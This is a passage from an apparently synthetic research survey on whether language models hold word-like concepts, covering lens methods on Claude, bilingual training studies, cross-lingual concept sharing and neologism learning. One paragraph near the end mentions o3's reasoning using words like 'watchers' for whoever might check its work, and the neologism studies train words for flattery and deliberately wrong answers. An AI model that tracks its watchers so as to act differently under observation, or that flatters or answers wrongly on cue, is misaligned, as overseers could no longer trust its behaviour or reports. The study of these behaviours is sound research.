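Gurnee and colleagues partly address this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with the word, stopping just before it. They averaged the states at that point and adjusted the average to pick out what distinguished that word from the others. The method works about equally well for short and long words. When they replaced *Tchaikovsky* with *Beethoven* in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from Russian to German. But they still have to choose the words in advance. They also trained a more compute-intensive method to produce whole phrases, which helps with concepts that take several words to express.

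The researchers acknowledge that a list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. This would be a serious problem for *kkita*, because a readout of *ring*, *finger* and *tight* would not show whether the ring was tight on the finger or the finger was tight in a glove.

### The geometry of concept directions

The vocabulary has more tokens than a state has numbers, so the token directions cannot all be at right angles. Researchers could therefore describe the same state as many different mixtures of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues limit the choice by using only a few directions at once, usually no more than 25, and allowing no negative amounts. The mixtures that meet these conditions make up what they call the J-space. These mixtures account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's states.

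The directions a model relies on may be close to the token directions without matching them. The researchers compared the token directions with features they had found using sparse autoencoders, without starting from words. One feature responded to the idea of a limit, and its closest tokens included *limits*, *Limit* and *lím*, roughly as one would expect of a concept with several names. In some layers, the next part of the network amplified such features even more than it did token directions. The researchers think these features may be closer to the real units, with token directions as an approximation.

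A category can also appear in the readout through its members. After the model had read the first few animals in a list of 80, the readout contained nearly all of them, including ones it had not reached yet. When the list was made up of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words already read at any point. The model seems to have represented the category by activating many animal words together. A category without a name might show up in the same way.

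Another experiment bears on whether concepts are discrete, a question that Malt's studies of gaits left open. The researchers blended the token embeddings of two countries in different proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit…". In the early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the state was usually close to that for one country or the other, and it switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

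This is evidence that the model sorts an unclear input into one of two known possibilities. It is weaker evidence about categories with borderline members, because nothing is partly France and partly China, and no ordinary text contains such blends. A better test would use a series of whole descriptions that gradually fit a category less well. If the states still switched abruptly, and at the same point in different tasks, the case for discrete concepts would be much stronger.

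### Replies to the workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that the J-space plays a role in Claude similar to that of the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all of them can use. The researchers take no position on how this kind of access relates to subjective experience, and Anthropic says the results don't settle whether Claude feels anything.

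In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also reject the idea that experience is anything more than information entering the workspace. But they stress that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and little of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain. They were struck that about 25 token directions could be active at once, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. The list experiments reduced this difference, since many of the active words belong to the same idea.

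Dehaene and Naccache suggested a further test based on conditioning experiments. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when there were words in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

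Butlin and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that the model can use some of its representations for both reporting and reasoning, and they regard this as the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the insides of language models. But they remain very uncertain whether models have subjective experience, and they doubt that the results establish a single workspace. The lens selects directions that strongly influence later output, so it could have grouped many representations that have little else in common and work by separate mechanisms.

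Their doubt also affects what we can conclude about concepts from the results. If the directions belong to one system, Claude may have a general way of reasoning with word-linked content. Otherwise, success with countries is weak evidence about other categories, and the uneven results for months, animals and numbers fit this possibility at least as well. Outside replication is important because Anthropic chose the commentators and studied its own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights.

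### Words for inner states

When Claude writes that it is desperate, it may be repeating the way people write, or the word may depend on something inside the model. Anthropic researchers studied such cases in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). According to Gurnee and colleagues, those researchers found that the same internal directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant. So a word such as "desperate" does track something in the model, but it seems to be a concept of desperation that applies to anyone. Its activity alone doesn't show that the model is desperate.

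While Claude was describing its stream of consciousness, *thinking* was among the lens's top ten tokens at 58% of the positions and layers examined, and *feeling* at 17%. These words appeared much less often among the model's likely next words, so the lens was not just picking up what Claude was about to write. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its style became flatter and more mechanical. Suppression had the same effect when Claude described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space directions therefore support writing about experience in general, which leaves open whether Claude's descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

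An emotion word can affect what a model does even if the model feels nothing. In one test, the researchers told Claude that its last choice had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat it or switch. The lens showed words such as *repeat* after "happy" and *switch* after "sad", and exchanging them reversed the choice. Claude could have made this decision just by knowing that people tend to repeat what makes them happy.

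The researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden subject usually appeared in the readout anyway. The word *damn* also appeared in 82% of these trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the version without assistant training. Neither appeared when the researchers told Claude to think about the subject.

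The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was registering its own failure. They acknowledge that the words could be a response to the instruction itself, and suppression almost always failed, which left few successes for comparison. An easier version of the task, in which the model succeeded about half the time, could distinguish the two explanations. If *damn* tracks failure, it should appear mainly in trials where the forbidden subject also appears.

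## Changing the language a model learns or is asked in

To find out whether learning different words would have given a model different concepts, researchers have to compare models that learned different languages, as psychologists compare speakers of Russian and English. Interventions can't show this because they change a model's internal state after it has finished learning.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran the closest counterpart so far, testing whether learning a second language changes how a model represents *English* concepts. They trained 40 small text-only models from scratch, each with 310 million parameters. They mainly compared models that learned only English with models that also learned one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All the models had the same design, tokenizer and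 training procedure. The training text came from BabyBabelLM, a collection that includes children's books, conversations between children and carers, and subtitles.

### Laying one model's map over another's

Training starts from random numbers, so every model ends up with its own coordinates. Two models could place English words in exactly the same arrangement, with one arrangement turned relative to the other. The researchers therefore looked for the rotation that best fits one model's states for 3,000 common English words to the other's:

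$$W^{\star} = \arg\min_{W^{\top}W = I} \lVert X^a W - X^b \rVert_F$$

$X^a$ and $X^b$ contain the two models' states, one word per row. The condition $W^{\top}W = I$ allows only rotations and mirror images, which leave the distances and angles within each map unchanged.

Suppose that states had only two numbers. The English-only model has *dog* at (3, 0) and *tree* at (0, 2), while the bilingual model has them at (0, 3) and (−2, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise fits the first map to the second perfectly. The researcher then applies the same turn to words that played no part in finding it:

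| Word | English-only model | After the turn | Bilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *white* | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| *red* | (5, 1) | (−1, 5) | (−1, 5) |
| *wedding dress* | (2, 3) | (−3, 2) | (−3, 3) |

In the last two columns, the direction from *white* to *red* points straight up, so a concept's second number is its position along this contrast. *Wedding dress* is at 2 in the English-only model and at 3 in the bilingual one, a difference of 1 toward the red end.

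For each contrast $i$, the researchers averaged such disagreements over a set $C$ of concepts:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\,x_w^a \cdot \hat{u}_i^a - x_w^b \cdot \hat{u}_i^b\,\right|$$

Here $x_w$ is the state for concept $w$ after alignment, and $\hat{u}_i$ is the unit vector from one end of the contrast to the other. The formula ignores which way a concept moved, so if *flag* had moved by 0.5 towards white, the average for the two concepts would be 0.75.

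Two English-only models also disagree if they started from different random numbers, known as seeds. The researchers subtracted the average disagreement between such models and reported the excess. If English-only models disagreed by 0.6 in the example, the excess would be 0.15.

The test used 1,000 English concepts from areas such as kinship, food, religion and law. It placed them along 50 contrasts, including white versus red, rice versus bread, and individualism versus collectivism. The researchers wrote the contrasts and fixed them before looking at any results.

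### A small but consistent difference

A bilingual model that splits its training evenly between English and another language can match an English-only model in length of training or in amount of English, but not both. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore matched each in turn, once with the same English documents for both models and once with different ones. Every bilingual model trained for 3,000 steps (about 98 million tokens), with half the tokens in English.

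| What the researchers matched | Steps for the English-only model | English documents | Disagreement between seeds | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount of English | 1,500 | same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| amount of English | 1,500 | different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| total training | 3,000 | same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| total training | 3,000 | different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

With eight languages this makes 32 comparisons, and Mukherjee and colleagues report an excess in all of them. But the excess is only about 7 to 17% of the disagreement between seeds. That baseline comes from just three pairs of models at each training length, and those pairs varied by about as much as the smaller excesses. If the baseline is too low, every comparison that uses it will show an excess, so the 32 positive results are much weaker evidence than 32 independent ones would be.

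The researchers trained only one bilingual model per language and condition, so they can't tell how much of any language's result is due to chance. This matters most for their examples of single concepts that moved towards one end of a contrast with one language and towards the other end with another. They chose these examples from 50,000 combinations of concept and contrast, some of which would show this pattern by chance.

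A second measure scored how much each concept's 25 nearest neighbours differed between models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.77 between English-only models and 0.79 between English-only and bilingual models. Models this small, trained on this little text, apparently don't learn consistent relations among English concepts, whether or not they learn another language.

The excess was largest in the middle layers and fell again towards the last ones. In the comparisons with shared documents, it averaged 0.386 in contextual states and 0.014 in token embeddings. Most of that gap comes from scale, because seeds also differ far more in contextual states. As a share of the difference between seeds, the excess is about 14% in contextual states and 11% in token embeddings. The peak in the middle layers is more convincing, since it remained when the researchers scaled all the states to the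 same length.

They also tested 100 common physical terms, such as body parts, to see whether the effect was limited to culturally loaded concepts. It was not, since the excess for the physical terms was 0.483, larger than for the main concepts.

### Language, culture or disturbance

At first sight this looks like weak relativity, but there are at least two other explanations.

One confound is that texts in different languages describe different lives. Brides in China traditionally wear red, so Chinese text will associate weddings with red regardless of how Chinese words divide up colours or clothes. A model that learns this association has learned something about weddings, which it could also have learned from an English book about China. The mixture of books, conversations and subtitles in BabyBabelLM also varies from language to language. Differences in how people live often confound human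 research too, as in the studies of people without exact number words.

The other explanation is that any second language disturbs the first, because the model has to store both in the same parameters. The physical terms fit this explanation well. But they don't rule out an effect of words, since languages also divide the body differently (Ukrainian *ruka* covers both the hand and the arm). Mukherjee and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

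Translation could separate language from culture. A researcher would collect text written in China and text written in Germany, and translate each into the other language. She would then train models on English plus one of the four resulting collections, with several seeds for each. Suppose *wedding dress* moved towards red by these invented amounts:

| Origin of the text | In Chinese | In German |
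|---|---|---|
| China | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Germany | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The effect of content is the difference between the row averages, 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and the effect of language is the difference between the column averages, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. In this case the shift would come almost entirely from what the texts describe.

A further group of models would measure how much learning any new vocabulary disturbs the English concepts. Their second "language" would be English with every word replaced by an invented one, so they would have to learn a new vocabulary but no new categories or culture. If Chinese and German changed the English concepts no more than this disguised English did, learning a new vocabulary would be enough to explain the changes, without linguistic relativity.

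Translations keep traces of the original language, so the separation wouldn't be perfect. But training small models under such controls is feasible. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) varied how much of each language its models learned and in which order. It tested structural priming, in which reading one sentence makes another with the same structure more likely, and found more robust priming between similar languages.

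### What models share across languages

If languages gave models very different concepts, models trained on different languages should have little in common. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of BERT, an older text-only model, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, found the rotation that best aligned two models' internal states on half of the roughly 1,650 sentences, and tested it on the rest. Relative to untrained models, the aligned states correlated at 0.054 in the first layer and 0.154 in the later middle layers.

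These correlations are low, but they are evidence of some common structure because the models were not trained on each other's languages. The researchers also used the models' states to predict brain activity in people listening to the story. Predictions fitted to English speakers also worked for French and Chinese speakers, although slightly less well. The agreement doesn't show that vocabulary has no effect, since all three versions tell the same story.

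Within a single multilingual model, the evidence for sharing is stronger and comes from interventions. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with the words for "skirt" and "mill". The researchers first have the model translate "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, save its states at the word to be translated, and average them. Then they have the model translate Estonian *seelik*, "skirt", into French, but replace its state at *seelik* with this average. If the model writes *moulin*, French for "mill", the average must carry the concept without fixing the language of the answer, because neither Estonian nor French contributed to it.

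The researchers tried this with 256 pairs of nouns at 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a text model with 1.7 billion parameters. For most language pairs, the model produced the new concept at least about as accurately as it translated that word normally. This was already true early in training, though the method worked better for languages with more training data. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports similar transfer between translation prompts in two Llama models after moving only the output of certain attention heads.

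Körner and colleagues read the translations and found that some apparent improvements were only changes in which sense of a word the model chose. French *femme* means both "woman" and "wife", and the model normally translated it as "woman" where the test expected "wife". An average taken from languages with a separate word for "wife" could lead the model to choose "wife" without making it better at translating. But this also suggests that a shared state can encode a distinction that a word in one of the languages does not.

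These nouns come from a list with a translation in every language, so they are mostly cases where vocabularies agree. A harder test would use the Korean verbs *kkita*, for tight fits, and *nehta*, for loose ones. Researchers could move the model's internal state from a sentence with *kkita* into one about a loose fit, then ask the model in English how hard it would be to pull the objects apart.

How much a model shares concepts across languages also depends on what it learned. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same concepts. The overlap was close to zero in GPT-2 and higher in Llama and Qwen models. The paper treats this as a counterexample to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on one representation of reality regardless of their training data. That conclusion seems premature,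 because GPT-2 was trained mostly on English and may not have learned enough Mandarin to process the translations.

Models also need to track which language they are processing. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found directions in the internal states of three models that correspond to differences between languages, such as English versus French. Most of these directions were nearly at right angles to one another, with more overlap between related languages. This arrangement would let a model change language while keeping a concept fixed. But shifting the states along these directions had only a limited effect on the text the models wrote, so the directions can't be the only thing that determines the language.

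Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, tested sharing between languages in a model that also accepts images. The model saw two coloured shapes and read a text describing which item each colour contained. It then had to say which item was in one of the shapes, such as the cone. Only the languages of the text and the question changed. When both were in English, the model was right 99.5% of the time and gave the correct item about 230 times the probability of the wrong one. With a Mandarin text and an Arabic question, accuracy fell to 90% and the ratio to about 16.

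So the link between the words for "yellow" in two languages can be weak even when the answer is usually right. However, some of the loss is unrelated to concepts, because Arabic prompts took up more tokens and about 12% of them were too long for the model even when everything was in Arabic.

This is consistent with the shifts in the bilingual models, and sharing states between languages could even cause them. If a model uses much the same state for "wedding dress" in Chinese and English, whatever it learns about wedding dresses from Chinese text will also change the English concept. If so, languages that share more with English should shift the English concepts more. Mukherjee and colleagues found no clear relation between the shifts and script or language family, but eight languages are too few to settle the question.

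### Do multilingual models work in English?

A multilingual model's shared concepts might also be mainly English ones. In 2024 Chris Wendler and others found that Llama 2, which learned mostly from English, often had English words in its middle layers while translating between other languages. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites this and later studies as evidence of internal "English-thinking". *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) found more generally that correct answers often appear in the middle layers in a language other than the one the model has to answer in.

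Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same internal states and showed that the answer depends on the method. The logit lens converts a state into likely words, and the tuned lens does the same with a trained correction for each layer. The third method doesn't use words, and instead identifies the language whose typical states are most similar to the state being tested.

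The logit lens indicated much more English than the other two methods. In Llama 3.1, for example, it still indicated a good deal of English at layers where the comparison of states already favoured the language of the task. When translating between two languages other than English, Llama 2 kept English words fairly probable, much more so than Apertus, a more multilingual model. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different aspect of what the model does, and that none directly reveals an internal working language.

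A model's internal state can decode to an English word without sharing that word's boundaries. When a model processes a Korean sentence about a ring on a finger, the logit lens might show *on* as the nearest common token, but the state could still group the ring with a cassette in its case, as Korean does. To test this, researchers could give an English-dominated model the same events in Korean and English, and train a probe on each set of states to tell tight fits from loose ones. If the model used English categories for both languages, the Korean probe would be no more accurate than the English one.

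### Changing the language of the question

Asking a trained model questions in another language takes much less computation than training a new one. *Under the Shadow of Babel* tested a small Qwen model on 400 short causal chains, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading, each in matching Chinese and English versions. The model attended more to subjects and to words such as "once" in Chinese, and more to verbs and words such as "then" in English. When the effect came first in the sentence, the model did worse, especially in Chinese, where this order is rare.

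The paper presents this as reasoning biases shaped by language. It seems more like a habit about word order, since the model's internal states were very similar across the two languages whenever it answered correctly. An unfamiliar sentence can mislead a model or a person without any difference in the underlying concepts of cause and effect.

Other researchers assign the model a linguistic identity. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Monolingual to Bilingual*, told two models that they were native speakers of one language or bilingual speakers of English and another. The models judged whether invented words sounded round or spiky, and whether real words were positive or negative. These are the percentages of answers that matched labels based on English speakers:

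| Assigned language | Llama 3.3, shapes | Llama 3.3, feelings | Qwen 2.5, shapes | Qwen 2.5, feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71 | 99 | 58 | 96 |
| Dutch | 65 | 56 | 66 | 21 |
| Chinese | 61 | 87 | 13 | 36 |
| English and Dutch | 51 | 50 | 67 | 68 |
| English and Chinese | 50 | 83 | 19 | 26 |

Changing the identity clearly changes the answers, but the table is weak evidence about concepts. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. With scores of 13% and 21%, either the model consistently reversed the English judgments or the scoring rejected many of its answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring required an exact match, so "joyful" counted as wrong when the label was "positive". The instructions were also in English for the bilingual identities and in Dutch or Chinese for the corresponding monolingual ones, so identity and prompt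 language changed together. A model told to be a Dutch speaker may also just be producing what it has read about Dutch speakers.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cleaner method with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It keeps the question and the final answer in English and changes only the language of the reasoning, by starting it with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". The researchers can then measure how far the model's states move from its states when it reasons in English.

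This method would suit the sorting tasks that psychologists use. A model could read English descriptions of tight and loose fits, reason about them in Korean or English, and choose the odd one out by number. If its choices matched the *kkita* category only when it reasoned in Korean, the effect would depend on the words the model was using at the time. The Russian speakers' advantage in distinguishing blues seems to depend on language in the same way.

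### Using models to measure languages

Some studies that look like tests of relativity in models use the models to study languages or their speakers. An early example is *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019). If grammatical gender affected how people see objects, as the much-disputed experiment on bridges had suggested, speakers should describe masculine and feminine objects with different words, and those differences should appear in ordinary text.

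Kann trained Word2Vec on Wikipedia in nine languages, including Spanish, French, Hebrew and Russian, using both the original text and a version in which a program had reduced words to their dictionary forms. In the reduced version, Spanish *la llave bonita* ("the pretty key") became *el llave bonito*, so the surrounding words no longer showed the noun's gender. A classifier then tried to predict the gender of each inanimate noun from its embedding. With the original text, it did up to 30 percentage points better than always guessing the more common gender, but with the reduced text it did not reliably beat that guess in any language.

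This is evidence against a large effect of grammatical gender on how people write about objects, but the study could have missed a modest one. In a second analysis, one of the Russian correlations reached 0.42, though Kann did not find it statistically significant. An effect on what people notice or remember might not show up in an encyclopedia.

Wang and colleagues used newer models in the same way to compare 196 concepts in 81 languages. For each language, they measured how close every pair of words was in each of two multilingual models, ranked the pairs, and correlated the rankings between languages. The average correlation was only about 0.09 with the first model and 0.07 with the second. Correlations were slightly higher for social and cultural words than for words for nature and motion (about 0.13 versus 0.08 in the first model, and 0.08 versus 0.02 in the second), but they were weak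 for both groups.

The "social and cultural" group is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes numerals, colours and words for time. Numerals have an obvious order in any language, so it would be useful to know how much of the difference remains without them. Languages spoken further apart differed more in this group, and less closely related languages differed more in every group.

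A low correlation could mean that two languages organise meanings differently or that the model learned one of them badly. Wang and colleagues had to drop Javanese because more than half of its words had identical embeddings. The models also learned all the languages together, and if the bilingual experiment is right, learning one language can change how a model represents another. Training a separate model for each language would avoid this, but many of the 81 languages probably have too little text. Wang and colleagues predict that people's own similarity judgments will match better across languages for social and cultural words than for words about nature and motion, which psychologists could test without a language model.

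## Teaching a model words for categories that have none

Tests that start from existing words, such as those using Wang and colleagues' list of concepts or the Jacobian lens's single-token directions, miss any category that has no word. Some researchers have therefore started adding new words to models.

### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words, or neologisms, because people and models divide the world differently. Its best example is the chess program AlphaZero. Lisa Schut and others extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so a program can have a useful concept that experts lack but can learn. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and a model trained on human text is much more likely to pick up human categories.

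They also think that new words keep researchers from seeing what they expect to see. In 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that it covers what people mean by the word, while a new name would leave open where the neuron's activity differs from that meaning.

A critic could reply that existing words are enough, because a phrase or a longer description can express whatever a single word can't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept may have a description, but say that it could be long and hard to combine with other words in the way *house* does in *houseboat* and *courthouse*. They mention Dutch *gezelligheid*, a cosy warmth often felt in company, and Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time. English has no single word for either, but English speakers can understand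 the explanations. The case for new words is therefore mostly one of convenience, but a lexical test limited to single words would miss a concept that takes a paragraph to describe.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the stronger possibility that models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They point out that a network with $N$ possible internal states allows $2^N$ ways of dividing those states into two groups, far more than anyone could describe. But they accept that most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the model does. The same count would apply to the states of a brain, so it doesn't show that models differ from people. Whether a trained model uses a distinction that people have no adequate concept for is an empirical question, and the paper mainly proposes ways to look for one.

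Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. The rebuilt states captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The rest could include concepts that are hard to put into words, or details that the descriptions left out. The figure rose during training, so some of the gap probably comes from the method. The descriptions also contained false details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty, so a description can help to rebuild a state without being accurate.

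### How neologism learning works

In the colour-naming chains, models learned invented words from examples in the prompt. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, instead trained a new word into Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that also accepts images and has had assistant training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary, and give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
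2. Freeze the rest of the model, so that training can change only this embedding.
3. Take ordinary questions and add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" stands for the new token. Pair each question with an answer that shows the behaviour and with one of the model's usual answers.
4. Adjust the embedding to make the first answer more probable and the second less so.

The name "~short" is only for the researchers' convenience. The model receives the new embedding, which has no connection with the English word *short*.

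For a question $x$, let $y_c$ be the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_r$ the usual one. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that the model assigns to an answer during training, and $p_0$ the probability it assigned before. The change for each answer is

$$r_c = \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)}, \qquad r_r = \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

and training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the examples:

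$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta(r_c - r_r)\big) - \ln \sigma(\beta r_c), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Before training, $r_c$ and $r_r$ are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. With $\beta$ set to 0.2, raising $r_c$ to 5 and lowering $r_r$ to −5 reduces the loss to 0.44. If training instead lowered $r_c$ to −5 and $r_r$ to −15, the gap between them would be the same, but the loss would rise to 1.44. The second term therefore prevents the embedding from succeeding just by making the usual answer very improbable.

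The researchers trained a word for each of seven behaviours, using 700 questions with three sampled answers each, and tested it on 100 new questions. They scored it by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training answers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training answers} - \text{usual score}}$$

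For example, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. A word that reduced the average to 22 would have closed half the gap.

New words also worked for five topics from AxBench, a set of tests for controlling models. The topics included islands and payments. On four of the five, the answers scored about as well as the training answers.

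### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model to define its new words, a method they call self-verbalization. The model's training had included no definitions of these words. The researchers asked for synonyms and posed 12 open questions, such as what kind of responses the word describes. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a written instruction.

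To check a definition, the researchers put it in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. These are the percentages of the gap closed:

| Behaviour | New word | Written definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| single-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| frequent use of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
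| flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The check on the written definitions tests only whether a definition produces a similar score, so a definition of a different category can pass. The training answers for the word for wrong answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or seriously flawed, but the written definition was to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Such replies score highly for wrongness, but they belong to a different category, nonsense. A correct synonym can also fail the check. The model gave *lengthy* as a synonym for the long-answer word, but asking for a "lengthy answer" closed only 13% of the gap.

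Many of the synonyms seem to come from the word whose embedding the researchers started with. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated*, *single* and *alone*. The short-answer word started as "accurate", and its synonyms included *exact*, *precise* and *accurate*. Training apparently gave the words a new effect on the model's answers without removing their old meanings, and the model described the old meanings when it gave synonyms.

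Research on older models gives another reason for caution. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained strings of embeddings that made GPT-2 perform a task, such as judging whether a film review was positive. They could make the words nearest to those embeddings spell out almost any unrelated text, usually while losing less than 2% in accuracy. They did this deliberately, and they read off the nearest words instead of asking the model to define the embeddings, but very different embeddings can evidently do the same job. Researchers should therefore train each new word from several starting points and trust only what the definitions have in common.

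### The strange case of "lack"

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for ten synonyms of its single-sentence word. Gemma's response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed synonyms including *no*, *lack*, *absence* and *void*. The researchers then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call *lack* a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models similarly even though people would see it as unrelated.

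The effect is large, but it doesn't require an unfamiliar concept. "A lack answer" isn't normal English, but a person might well guess that it means an answer with something missing. Nobody seems to have asked people to write a "lack answer", which would test whether the synonym works only for models. Google makes both models, so shared training data could explain why the effect transfers from one to the other.

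The other synonyms provide a partial control. Asking for a "text answer" shortened Gemma's answers almost as much, to 17.7 sentences, while asking for a "record answer" left them at 42.8. So *lack* is not the only noun that shortens answers, though not every odd noun does. A better control would use many ordinary nouns that the model had not suggested.

A model may also invent words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained Mistral 7B, a text-only model, on a new word for answers suited to young children. When they asked the model what the word meant, it sometimes produced words such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new token, which the model had never learned to produce.

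Models sometimes use ordinary words in odd ways without being taught new ones. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported unusual uses of words such as *watchers*, *vantage* and *disclaim* in the reasoning text of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This is weak evidence of distinct concepts. If *watchers* means whoever might be checking the model's work, it is only an odd name for a familiar idea. Training that rewards correct answers may also let strange wording spread as a habit, because the wording hardly affects the reward. The evidence would be stronger if one of these words kept the same meaning across many tasks, no ordinary phrase had that meaning, and replacing the word changed the model's answers.

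### Would phrases have done as well?

Park and colleagues compared new words directly with phrases. They trained one word for answers of fewer than 50 words and another for the child-friendly answers. They then gave the untrained model the written instructions that they had used to generate the training answers:

| Behaviour | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by the instruction |
|---|---|---|
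| short answers | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| answers for young children | 69.2% | 85.7% |

The phrase was about as good in the first case and better in the second. But the researchers had used those phrases to create both categories, so suitable phrases were certain to exist. The same is true of the seven behaviours that Hewitt and colleagues tested.

They also tried a category that is much harder to convey in words: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. A person can describe this category, but the description gives a small model no method for writing such answers. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with a trained word for the category, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. The word was trained on hundreds of examples, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of data. The researchers didn't test a written description.

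### Did the model already have the category?

Neologism learning changes only one embedding, so the model's responses to the new word depend on abilities it already had. This does not establish that the model already had the category and that training merely found a name for it.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, show why this doesn't follow. They also froze a model and trained a single input vector, but to make the model reproduce one particular text. With the right vector, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book almost perfectly. It could do the same with 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, though no one would say that it already had a concept of that random list.

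A single embedding could memorise an arbitrary category, because labelling 700 examples as members or non-members takes at most 700 bits, and a single vector supplied a Llama model with 3 billion parameters with about 3,400 bits about random text. Hewitt and colleagues tested their words on new questions, so memorisation can't explain their results. But a word that works on new questions could still express a combination that the model had never used before the word was trained. For example, a word for "short and flattering" would be easy to learn, whether or not the model had ever treated such answers as a group.

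Three controls would help to separate the two possibilities.

- **Arbitrary categories.** If a model learns words for arbitrary groupings just as easily, its success with a meaningful category says little about what it had before. Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Park and colleagues made this comparison.
- **Amount of data.** A category that is already in place should need only a few examples. With ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average for five of the behaviours, while Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. This may mean that the categories were less available to Gemma, or that it is worse at learning from prompts.
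- **Transfer to new tasks.** A model that has learned "~short" only as a request should also be able to judge whether someone else's answer is ~short. So far, researchers have mostly tested new wordings and combinations. When Hewitt and colleagues trained words with a single form of request, pairs of them closed 52% of the gap on average, and training with more varied requests raised this to 76%. In Park's study, adding the short-answer word reduced the effect of the child-friendly word from 69% to 23%.

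### A proposed lexical-gap test

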